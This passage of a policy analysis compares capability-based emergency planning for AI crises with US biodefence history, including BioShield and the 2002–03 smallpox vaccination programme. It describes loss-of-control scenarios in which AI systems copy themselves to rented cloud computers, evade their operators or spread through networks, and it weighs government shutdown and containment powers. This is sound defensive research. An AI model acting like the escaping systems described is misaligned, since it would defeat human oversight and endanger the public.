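Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and pandemic flu. If planners rank capabilities by how many scenarios call for them, a capability useful only against terrorists can count in up to 12 scenarios, while one useful only in natural disasters and epidemics can count in at most three, however common those events are. The skew matters less for general capabilities, such as treating large numbers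 of injured people, which nearly every scenario requires.

Some of the scenarios were also too mild. They included a major hurricane, but after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 a White House review said they "do not fully anticipate some of the worst disaster scenarios". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, an opinion article in Domestic Preparedness, a journal for emergency managers, criticised the flu scenario. That scenario is usually cited as assuming 87,000 deaths, but the government's own 2006 pandemic plan allowed for 200,000 to 2 million, and Covid-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans.

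Writing new scenarios would have cost little compared with preparing for the wrong ones. But Mengesha and colleagues say that the fixed set of scenarios kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. A government that plans by capability still has to update its scenarios, and it may forget to because the list seems to apply to everything.

### Britain's 23 capabilities

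The UK has a similar exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the latest assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science red-teamed the assessment, looking for weaknesses as an opponent would. The government says it is addressing "systemic findings" but has not published them, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities are weak.

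A separate assessment covers the local groups that coordinate emergency services and councils. Since a pilot in September 2024, officials have examined how ready these groups are for evacuations, floods, cyber attacks and large numbers of deaths, among other things. They have used the results to find mismatches between local and national plans that a review of ministries alone would miss.

The national assessment shares the problems of the risk register. It tests the government against official reasonable worst cases, and loss of control of AI had no entry in the 2025 register. Unless officials have added an unpublished scenario, the assessment can show whether the government could cope with a power cut, but not whether it could find and stop an AI system that caused one. The Cabinet Office is considering using several scenarios for each risk and plans to apply the lessons of its review from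 2027.

### A capability table for AI crises

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to supply the missing scenarios. Their pilot covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each kind, they chose three questions, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The answers can combine in eight ways for each kind of crisis, or 32 in all, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination. They report 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations apparently have none.

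Like any such grid, this one covers only the questions the team asked. The team asked whether someone caused the crisis deliberately for biological and cyber attacks, but not for loss of control, so the collection could omit a scenario in which a person sets an AI system free on purpose. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe ones, which tilts the collection towards disasters.

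The team then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. Assessors put three yes-or-no questions to each capability in each scenario:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

The assessors score a capability's effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3, only if they judge it applicable. An effectiveness score of 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis. A side-effects score of 1 means it requires only money and effort, while a 3 means it causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the crisis.

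Timing can change the scores. Assessors look for the earliest moment when a need exists, a well-meaning government would agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. For a shutdown, that moment may come some time after the first warning, because officials would have to believe the warning before they agreed to act.

### One row of the table

The example below considers one capability, cutting off a deployed AI system, in five invented scenarios with invented ratings. Severity runs from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

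| Scenario | Severity | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system copies itself to rented cloud computers | 3 | yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 |
| Freely downloaded systems evade their operators | 2 | yes | no | no | 1 | 3 |
| A company's chatbot gives dangerous biological advice | 2 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| An AI-run cyber attack disrupts power supplies | 1 | yes | no | yes | 2 | 3 |
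| A government uses AI to make its rule permanent | 2 | no | – | – | – | – |

The last scenario gets no scores because the government is itself the threat and would not use the power. Officials can now apply any of five decision rules to the same ratings. Each rule counts the scenarios that meet its conditions:

| Rule | Conditions | Scenarios that count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | cloud, chatbot | 40% |
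| Decisive only | effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | cloud | 20% |
| Do no harm | effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | chatbot | 20% |
| No substitute | necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | cloud, cyber attack | 40% |
| Worst case | as above, with severity 3 | cloud | 20% |

A minister can repeat this for every capability, then rank the capabilities by the share under the rule the government prefers. The ratings stay the same if the next minister prefers a different rule.

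The example also shows a weakness in the "no substitute" and "worst case" rules, which set no limit on side effects. The cyber attack therefore counts in favour of the shutdown power even though using it would do severe harm. Officials would need to check such cases one by one before giving anyone the power.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Time limited how many they could rate, since covering all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios means filling 1,820 cells with up to five judgements each, or up to 9,100 judgements per assessor. They also gave the ratings themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They experimented with language models as extra assessors but say the models' ratings must first be checked against those of experts. They therefore present the results as illustrations of what the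 method could find.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios (one of 28) and containing a deployed system in 32% (nine of 28), the highest share for any capability. Coordination is nearly always useful, but it is rarely enough to end a crisis, which containment can do despite being needed less often.

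The team suggests that if the ranking stays stable with more data, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. That is plausible, but the rules are less independent than they look. Four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2, so a capability that scores well under one of them is likely to score well under the others. The fifth rule uses a different effectiveness threshold, and it was the only one that changed the ranking.

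Most worryingly, the pilot's assessors thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities reliably enough to do without advance work. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks, where existing health and security agencies could already do part of the work.

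In some loss-of-control scenarios, assessors judged 12 of the 13 capabilities necessary, meaning the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the 12 right, it would have only a 28% chance of getting them all right (0.9¹²). Partial preparation would then be worth much less than it seems. But the assessors may have judged too many capabilities necessary, since nobody has seen such a response succeed or fail.

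### Whether the method avoids prediction

One objection to choosing capabilities is that planners still make a prediction when they choose the scenarios, even though they say they don't need to predict which crisis will happen. If every scenario counts equally, loss of control gets about a quarter of the weight in the AI pilot because it is one of four kinds of crisis. Terrorism got 80% of the weight in the American scenarios in the same way.

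Mengesha and colleagues admit that leaving out weights is not neutral, and that adding them would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. They compare their collection of crises with the Government Office for Science's five AI scenarios. Every crisis could happen in at least two of the five, but only about 14% of the collection fits Slow Burn, the scenario in which AI advances least. A government that prepared for the whole collection would be betting against Slow Burn, and could waste much of its spending if that scenario happened.

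Robust decision making handles prediction better because it can show which predictions matter. In the terrorism insurance study, officials only needed to judge whether a future Congress would pay uninsured owners anything, not exactly how much. The break-even probability for smallpox vaccination works the same way. In both cases officials must still make a prediction, but it is easier to make and everyone can see it.

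Some results don't depend on the weights. The California plan failed when three particular conditions occurred together, and this would be true however many of the 200 futures contained them. But the count of 120 failures depends on which futures RAND sampled, so it doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The Dutch Delta Programme also relies on a chosen range of futures, the climate scenarios that the national weather institute published in 2023. It hasn't examined how its plans would perform if sea level rose faster than in any of those scenarios.

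Planners could run a similar check on the AI table. If one capability scores higher than another in all four kinds of crisis, it ranks higher overall no matter how planners weight each kind. Mengesha and colleagues have already calculated separate rankings for each kind, but they would need many more ratings before such a result meant much. Even then, the table could not show how much to spend, because it contains no costs.

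### What governments lack for an AI emergency

Planners can also test a list of capabilities by checking whether people who started from different scenarios arrived at the same items. Three other studies of AI emergencies allow a rough comparison, though they share many assumptions about AI and draw on much of the same literature.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three events: a loss of control of an AI system, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at an AI company could have warned the government but didn't know whom to contact. The study recommends a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular interviews with employees, and government auditors inside the companies,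 like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also calls for a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. At the time, the federal government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention risks from AI.

Somani and colleagues found similar gaps a year later. Governments and companies had no shared definition of loss of control, no agreement on its warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments relied mainly on AI companies to detect problems, with little independent checking. The report recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

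RAND also used exercises to find out which capabilities officials would want. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyber attack of unknown origin. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

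The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they first needed to find out quickly who or what was responsible. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system at short notice, backup communications and infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis. Many of these experts work for AI companies, so the government would probably need agreements with those companies in advance. The players thought an effective response to the AI agents might be nearly impossible, largely because the designers had let the agents spread so far before the second meeting.

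*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Shutdown powers help only in the first group. In the second, people would have to rely on whatever they had protected beforehand, such as electricity and communication systems that an AI system couldn't reach. A government that had prepared only shutdown powers would therefore be unprepared for the worst case.

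Some of the gaps have begun to close. According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies have had to report serious AI incidents under California law since January 2026 and under EU law since August, and a New York law will apply from January 2027. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But a reporting law is of little use if the agency that receives a report can't investigate it or order anyone to act, and listing AI incidents in an emergency plan doesn't give an agency that ability.

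The easiest improvement is to decide who would be in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check which contacts they already have with AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments did not build such networks until the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack and the Covid-19 pandemic were under way. In the UK, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 capabilities assessment, but no institution is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require from all departments together.

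## How competing pictures of the future shape spending

Ministers and legislators have to find the money for missing capabilities, but for an unprecedented threat they have no past losses to compare with the cost. They have to rely on somebody's picture of the future, and rival groups usually offer them different ones. In the United States, a picture of biological attack attracted backers, agencies and tens of billions of dollars, though much of the money came only after a real attack. Governments now face a similar choice between different pictures of AI.

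### Shared visions and reassuring plans

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and politics shape each other, call a widely shared picture of this kind a sociotechnical imaginary. They define such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology (quoted in the British Society for Literature and Science's 2017 review of their edited book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*). A vision is institutionally stabilised when laws, agencies and budgets keep it going after its first supporters have left.

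*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as a responsible regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while the South Korean government presented nuclear power as a route to national development. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions explain why the two countries reacted so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. With only two countries, it is hard to separate the effect of these visions from that of other differences, such as South Korea's lack of oil and gas.

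Although the definition refers to desirable futures, it can also apply to threats such as a smallpox attack, because a feared future usually comes with a desirable one in which the government has bought the right protection. Biodefence advocates described an epidemic and also a country with enough vaccine, trained doctors and laboratories to stop it, all of which a government can budget for.

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people but aren't workable. Oil executives promised to collect 10 million gallons of spilled oil from the sea, regulators tried to convince people that everyone could leave crowded Long Island after a nuclear accident, and the US Postal Service planned to deliver mail after a nuclear war. According to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, members of Congress asked who would still be alive to write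 or read the letters.

Such plans can look credible because planners adapt them from plans for familiar disasters. An electricity company restores power after storms every year, so it adapts its storm plan to a reactor accident. But repair crews generally turn up for work after a storm, whereas after a meltdown they might stay with their families. Guillén criticises Clarke for not settling whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters worse by giving staff false confidence. Guillén suspects they make disasters worse.

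Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to check whether an untested plan is realistic. If a plan assumes that 600,000 cars will leave an area in six hours, but the roads can carry only 20,000 cars an hour, the evacuation will take 30 hours.

### Biodefence before 2001

In the mid-1990s a small group of American scientists and security officials began to argue that the country was dangerously exposed to biological attack. Lakoff names among them the smallpox expert D. A. Henderson; Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning biologist; and Richard Clarke, a counter-terrorism adviser to two presidents. Tara O'Toole, who later helped design Dark Winter, pointed to weaknesses in hospitals and health departments. Ken Alibek, who had run the Soviet bioweapons programme before defecting, described how large it had been.

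The advocates had real evidence, but it was indirect. The Soviet Union and Iraq had run secret weapons programmes, and in 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Lederberg thought terrorists would most likely get smallpox from old samples, which laboratories in a hundred countries might still hold. But the Soviet programme had the resources of a superpower and the Tokyo attack was chemical, so neither showed that a terrorist group could carry out a mass biological attack.

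At a meeting in 1999, government biodefence experts agreed unanimously that smallpox was the main biological threat. They chose it because it was deadly and contagious and few Americans were protected, not because they thought an attack was likely. Biological attack competed with other threats that might replace the Soviet Union in defence planning, including nuclear proliferation, the Y2K computer bug and the rise of China.

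By 2001 the advocates had won some funding. The CDC, the federal public health agency, gave local health departments $40 million a year to prepare for bioterrorism. The national stockpile of drugs and vaccines, created in 1999, received about $50 million a year, according to Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002).

### What the anthrax letters changed

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) added up what the federal government budgeted for biological threats before and after, in billions of dollars:

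| Financial year | Total | Health department | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 0.3 | – |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 3.0 | – |
| 2003 | 5.6 | 4.0 | – |
| 2004 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 4.1 | – |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 4.0 | – |

The 2001 financial year ended that September, so its budget mostly reflects decisions made before the attacks. The total almost quadrupled the next year, and the health department's share rose ninefold. Years of argument had produced no comparable increase. The anthrax letters followed the attacks of 11 September by only a week, so annual budgets can't be used to tell which had more effect, but together they are clearly the main reason for the increase.

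The advocates' picture had more influence on what the government bought. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and a government responding only to the letters would have bought antibiotics and mail screening. Congress also paid for protection against smallpox, which nobody had used. The bioterrorism law that President Bush signed in June 2002 provided $4.6 billion, including $640 million for smallpox vaccine, according to Government Executive.

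Earlier advocacy had also created programs that could receive the money. Funding for the stockpile rose from $50 million to $644 million in 2002, which was easier because the stockpile already existed. A government that had to create an agency first would probably have spent the money more slowly, and perhaps on something else.

Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* recounts the FBI's allegation that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence scientist at an American army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. If he did, the attack that did most to expand biodefence came from within the field. That would have been a reason to check laboratory staff more carefully rather than to give more people access to dangerous pathogens. Congress could not have known this in 2001, when the letters seemed to confirm the warnings about terrorists and hostile states.

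The same picture may explain why prevention received little money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2% of the spending since 2001 went on preventing states and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons. The centre campaigns for more prevention, so it has an interest in the comparison, but classifying a few programmes differently wouldn't change such a large difference much.

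### How Project BioShield buys a countermeasure

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that nobody had. Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, gave them a customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, a 2007 briefing for Congress, describes the steps from a threat to a purchase:

1. The homeland security department, DHS, consults 30 to 40 experts on whether a particular agent threatens national security.
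2. The DHS secretary decides whether to declare it a "material threat". BioShield can't buy anything for that agent without this declaration.
3. The health department estimates what an attack would do to public health and checks whether an effective countermeasure already exists.
4. If one is needed, the two departments' secretaries recommend buying it, and the president approves. President Bush delegated this decision to the director of the White House budget office.
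5. The health department sets the requirements, such as how many doses it needs and how well they must work, then invites bids and signs a contract.
6. The company develops the product and delivers it to the stockpile, and the government pays.

None of these steps requires an estimate of the probability of an attack. A material threat declaration doesn't compare the agent with others or indicate how urgently the country needs a countermeasure. By about the time BioShield began, DHS had made four declarations, covering anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear agents. It made nine more in September 2006, after its first bioterrorism risk assessment had helped it choose which agents to consider. The National Research Council later judged that assessment's method unsuitable for managing risk.

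Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases in October 2003, nine months before it passed the BioShield Act. This protected the fund from much of the yearly competition for money, although Congress could still reduce it. The government could sign contracts up to eight years before delivery. Under the U.S. Code (2010), it could also buy a product that regulators had not yet approved if enough research or clinical evidence supported it.

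The first BioShield contract went to VaxGen in November 2004. The company was to deliver 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose. In December 2006 the government cancelled the contract because VaxGen had missed a deadline. It was the largest BioShield contract, making up 38% of the $2.3 billion awarded by mid-2007.

BioShield removed the risk that nobody would buy a finished product, but not the risk that development would fail. Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a 40% chance of working. A company that gets paid only on success needs at least $750 million to break even on average, not counting manufacturing costs. A small company may also run out of cash before it finishes development. In December 2006 Congress allowed the government to pay up to half of a contract's value as a company reached agreed milestones,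 which shifted some of the risk to taxpayers.

### From 20,000 vaccinations to 10.5 million

Advocates of biodefence disagreed most about vaccinating people in advance, which, unlike keeping a stockpile in a warehouse, can harm people's health. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), written by a committee that the CDC had asked for advice, describes how the vaccination plan developed.

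In June 2001 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the American government, advised against vaccinating health workers for smallpox in advance because the risk of an attack was low. A year later, after the anthrax letters, it supported vaccinating small teams that would investigate and treat the first cases. Its chairman, John Modlin, suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people. He said the committee had been told that the risk was low but not zero, and that the committee couldn't quantify it.

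Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough after an attack. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, reportedly preferred to wait for a safer vaccine before offering vaccination to the public. Henderson opposed mass vaccination because of the side effects, although he had done more than almost anyone to warn about smallpox.

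In October 2002 the advisory committee raised its figure to 500,000 because it had realised that patients would go to the nearest emergency room instead of a designated smallpox hospital. Modlin called the new number a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, based on about 100 workers at each of 5,100 hospitals. But White House officials had already suggested the same number, and some people suspected them of pressuring the committee. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, gives a third explanation, that the target was the sum of the states' own plans.

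President Bush announced the programme on 13 December 2002. Vaccination would be compulsory for selected troops and voluntary for civilians, in three phases:

- 500,000 health workers, in 30 days
- up to 10 million more health workers, police officers, firefighters and other emergency staff
- members of the public who insisted on it, from 2004, with a new vaccine

The first phase had a medical justification. Health workers had eradicated smallpox by ring vaccination, which means vaccinating each patient's contacts and then the contacts of those contacts. *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (Rose, 2006) explains that these workers had themselves been vaccinated. By 2002 few Americans had recent protection, so response teams had to be vaccinated before they could safely begin ring vaccination. This did not justify offering the vaccine to the public, which fitted no known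 strategy for controlling smallpox.

### Why the programme stalled

Vaccinations began on 24 January 2003. Meeting the target required almost 117,000 a week, but only 1,000 people received the vaccine in the first two weeks, and after that the rate was 3,000 to 5,000 a week. Even at 5,000 a week, the first phase would have taken nearly two years. The government still opened the second phase in March.

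Late that month, two women in the civilian programme and a man in the military one died of heart attacks within 22 days of vaccination. All three had heart disease or risk factors for it, and researchers later found no evidence that the vaccine raised the rate of heart attacks. Heart inflammation was more worrying because military doctors thought the vaccine probably caused it. Many states suspended vaccination. Weekly vaccinations fell below 1,500, then to a few hundred by the end of April. In August 2004, five people were vaccinated nationwide.

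By the end of October 2003, 37,901 civilians had received the smallpox vaccine. *Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003* (2005) counts 822 reports of health problems afterwards, 100 of them serious. The serious reports included 85 hospital admissions, two permanent disabilities and three deaths. The vaccine didn't necessarily cause all of these problems.

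Twenty-one of the serious cases involved heart inflammation, or about one for every 1,800 people vaccinated. The 1968 data that Banks and Anderson used implied one severe reaction of any kind for every 83,000. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows why old safety data were a weak basis for a new programme. Careful screening does seem to have protected people from the dangers doctors expected. Doctors found no preventable life-threatening reactions and no cases of the vaccine virus spreading to another person.

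The heart cases ended the programme, but it was running at about 4% of the planned rate even before they became widely known. Yet 61% of emergency staff in one survey and 73% in another had said they were willing to be vaccinated. Money was one reason for the slow start. The government had expected the states' insurance schemes for injured workers to cover side effects, but many resisted, and Congress didn't pass a compensation plan until April. Two large unions in California had meanwhile been advising their members to refuse vaccination.

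The other main reason was that nobody had explained why the vaccinations were urgent. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, a chapter of the same report, concludes that health workers knew the vaccine's risks but had no way to judge its benefits. President Bush had said there was no information that an attack was imminent. Some intelligence may have been secret, and one hospital executive said colleagues had wondered whether the government knew something worse than it was saying.

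Some organizations tied their decisions to specific events instead of relying on guesses. One university health system decided to vaccinate its staff against smallpox only if a case occurred anywhere in the world, the government gave information about a serious risk, or somebody found the virus outside its two official stores. This was, in effect, an if-then commitment, a promise to act once a named threshold is crossed.

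Many health workers connected the smallpox vaccination programme with the coming war in Iraq. News reports in 2002 quoted unnamed officials who said Iraq had the smallpox virus. After the invasion, American inspectors found no direct evidence that it did. The declared end of major combat seems to have made vaccination feel even less urgent.

The 30-day target resembles one of Clarke's fantasy documents, since it was a firm promise that nobody had checked against the number of willing volunteers. But the programme did more than reassure. It had vaccinated about 39,000 people by the end of 2003, under 8% of the government's first target but nearly twice what the advisory committee had first proposed. J. Michael Lane, the former eradication official who had criticised Dark Winter's assumptions, told Scientific American that he would have vaccinated about 40,000 emergency workers and then relied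 on tracing contacts. The CDC also decided that it had enough vaccinated staff to respond to an outbreak, but it said so only after the larger target was out of reach, so its decision isn't strong evidence of success.

### The critics and the defenders

The critics' best evidence is the work that health departments stopped doing. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local departments said that work on smallpox had harmed their preparations for other kinds of bioterrorism. The Institute of Medicine lists delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics and cuts to tobacco control. One county was trying to contain a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time. The government at first provided no extra money for the vaccinations. Health officials said they had already spent most of that year's $940 million for bioterrorism, largely on anthrax, according to Relias Media's *Bioterrorism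 brings wave of dilemmas for hospitals*.

These reports came from departments that wanted more funding, and nobody seems to have counted the resulting illnesses. The harm is still plausible, because a nurse who spends the day vaccinating volunteers against smallpox can't spend it screening people for tuberculosis, which was already killing Americans.

Critics also suspected that people with something to gain had exaggerated the threat. Alibek argued for widespread vaccination while he was vice chairman of Advanced Biosystems, a company that researched treatments for biological weapons. His position is a reason to check his claims, but he also knew more about Soviet weapons than almost anyone in the West. Henderson fits this account less well, because he had a stake in biodefence as the founder of a biodefence centre but opposed the field's most ambitious programme.

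One defender, Michael Scardaville of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Public Health and National Security Planning* (2002) that a government can't safely leave all vaccination until after an attack. The vaccine prevents illness only if people get it within about four days of exposure. Confirming a case could take 8 to 24 hours and delivering vaccine from the stockpile another 12 to 24, which would use up 20 to 48 of the 96 hours. Doctors in a hurry would also be more likely to miss people for whom the vaccine was dangerous, such as pregnant women and people with weak immune systems.

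This is a strong argument for having the vaccine and a delivery plan ready, since no factory could produce hundreds of millions of doses in four days. It is a weaker argument for vaccinating the public in advance, because a stockpile near the people who need it would save much of the same time without the side effects. The failure of the vaccination programme therefore does not undermine the defenders' case for stockpiling.

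Scardaville also hoped that vaccination would deter attackers by making smallpox less useful to them. It might have done so if most Americans had been protected, but only 39,000 people, about 0.01% of the population, were vaccinated. A large stockpile could also deter an attack, but the absence of an attack wouldn't show that the stockpile had worked.

The third argument, dual use, is that most biodefence money pays for things that are useful in other emergencies. Hospitals that can treat hundreds of anthrax patients, for example, can also treat hundreds of people after an earthquake. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) reports that the government had spent or budgeted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence since 2001, of which 82% went to programmes that also had other goals. Only $13.9 billion was for biodefence alone, and BioShield accounted for about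 42% of that.

But Sell and Watson classified programmes by their goals, not by what they achieved. Their total also overstates spending prompted by the threat, because it includes programmes for which biodefence was only a secondary goal. Rose notes that dual use had "powerful political appeal", since hardly anyone objects to better protection against all diseases. The smallpox programme was also supposed to strengthen public health, but it took staff away from work on other diseases. The most general programmes faced cuts too. The 2014 budget proposed $658 million for state and local preparedness, 30% less than in 2002.

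### Two pictures of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. After a better AI model is invented, companies still have to turn it into reliable products, and people have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

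On this view, governments will have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, for example through better cyber defences, incident reporting and more expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because this concentrates power and fails badly once somebody gets round the restrictions.

In the rival picture, AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything, perhaps by automating AI research, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. If that happens, a government may have only months to respond, and a mistake could be permanent. AI's abilities have improved faster than most forecasters expected, which fits this picture better. But that doesn't refute the first picture, whose main claim is that people and companies adopt new technology slowly.

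People who expect superintelligence soon also disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks people can control it may want their own country to build it first, while someone who doubts this may want nobody to build it. Three pictures therefore compete for money and laws:

| Picture | What it justifies | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly, like electricity | training, cyber defence, stronger existing regulators | companies that sell or use AI, existing agencies |
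| Superintelligence is near and controllable | data centres, chips, power stations, military AI | leading AI developers, chip makers, energy and defence companies |
| Superintelligence is near and hard to control | safety tests and research, or a ban | safety researchers and institutes, campaigners for a pause |

### The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. It based the taskforce on the one that had obtained Covid-19 vaccines. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities and pays for research on controlling them. By 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year.

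No AI disaster had occurred, so the institute is among the better evidence that a picture of the future can change a government's budget without one. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Although these releases caused no large-scale harm, they made powerful AI seem much closer to people who had never thought about it. Ministers also wanted the taskforce to help Britain develop and use AI, so people who expected a catastrophe and people who expected economic growth could both support the funding.

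The sum is modest, at roughly $85 million. Without adjusting for inflation or the size of the two countries, that is close to the combined $90 million a year that American health departments and the national stockpile received before the anthrax letters. The UK's 2025 spending review also gave £2 billion over several years to a plan for expanding the country's computing power and use of AI, so the government was funding more than one picture of the future, but not equally.

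In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, including AI's possible use in chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The new name probably made the institute easier to defend, because a minister who doubts that superintelligence is near can still want to know whether a chatbot helps people make weapons.

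### The American plan and the proposed ban

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race that the United States must win. It contains more than 90 measures, many of them meant to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres and sell American AI abroad. Developers, chip makers and energy companies would gain most from these. Under the plan, officials would also test advanced models for national security risks, support research on understanding and controlling AI, and tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

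Congress would have to provide any new money for the plan, as it did for the American counterpart of the UK institute, for which it provided up to $10 million in 2024. But the plan can still influence where existing money goes. For example, it directs agencies to consider how strictly a state regulates AI when they award some federal funds, so a state that passed a strict safety law could lose money.

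The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is based on the opposite fear. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason, which generally opposes regulation, argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would also cover existing systems. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

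The new department would need money, but most of the cost of a ban would fall on AI companies, their investors, and anyone who would have benefited from the AI those companies didn't build. Those costs wouldn't appear in the federal budget, so a ban can look cheaper than a vaccine stockpile even if it costs the economy far more.

Private money also supports competing pictures of the future. Leading the Future, a political group, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to people working on the dangers of advanced AI. As with Alibek's company, these interests are a reason to check the claims of all sides, but they don't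 show which picture is right.

If an AI disaster happens, the American experience suggests that much of the new money will go to existing agencies and to threats they have already described. The UK institute already tests whether models could help somebody make a biological weapon, so it could expand that work quickly. Nobody has done similar preparatory work on the power to shut down a data centre.

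## How much evidence governments require before acting

The anthrax letters of 2001 raised American biodefence budgets more than years of warnings had. A government preparing before the first attack or accident has to act on weaker evidence, and people disagree about how weak that evidence can be. With AI, some want proof of harm before any strict new law, while others think that if lawmakers wait for proof, they will act too late.

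### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI risks for governments, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to find out how they affect society. Officials who act early may impose ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to a danger they could have reduced.

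Computing thresholds show how an early rule can go wrong. Some governments decide which AI models to regulate based on how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

Waiting for evidence has its own risks. Major laws usually take years to draft and pass, while the best AI models improve significantly from month to month. Some mistakes are also permanent. For example, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

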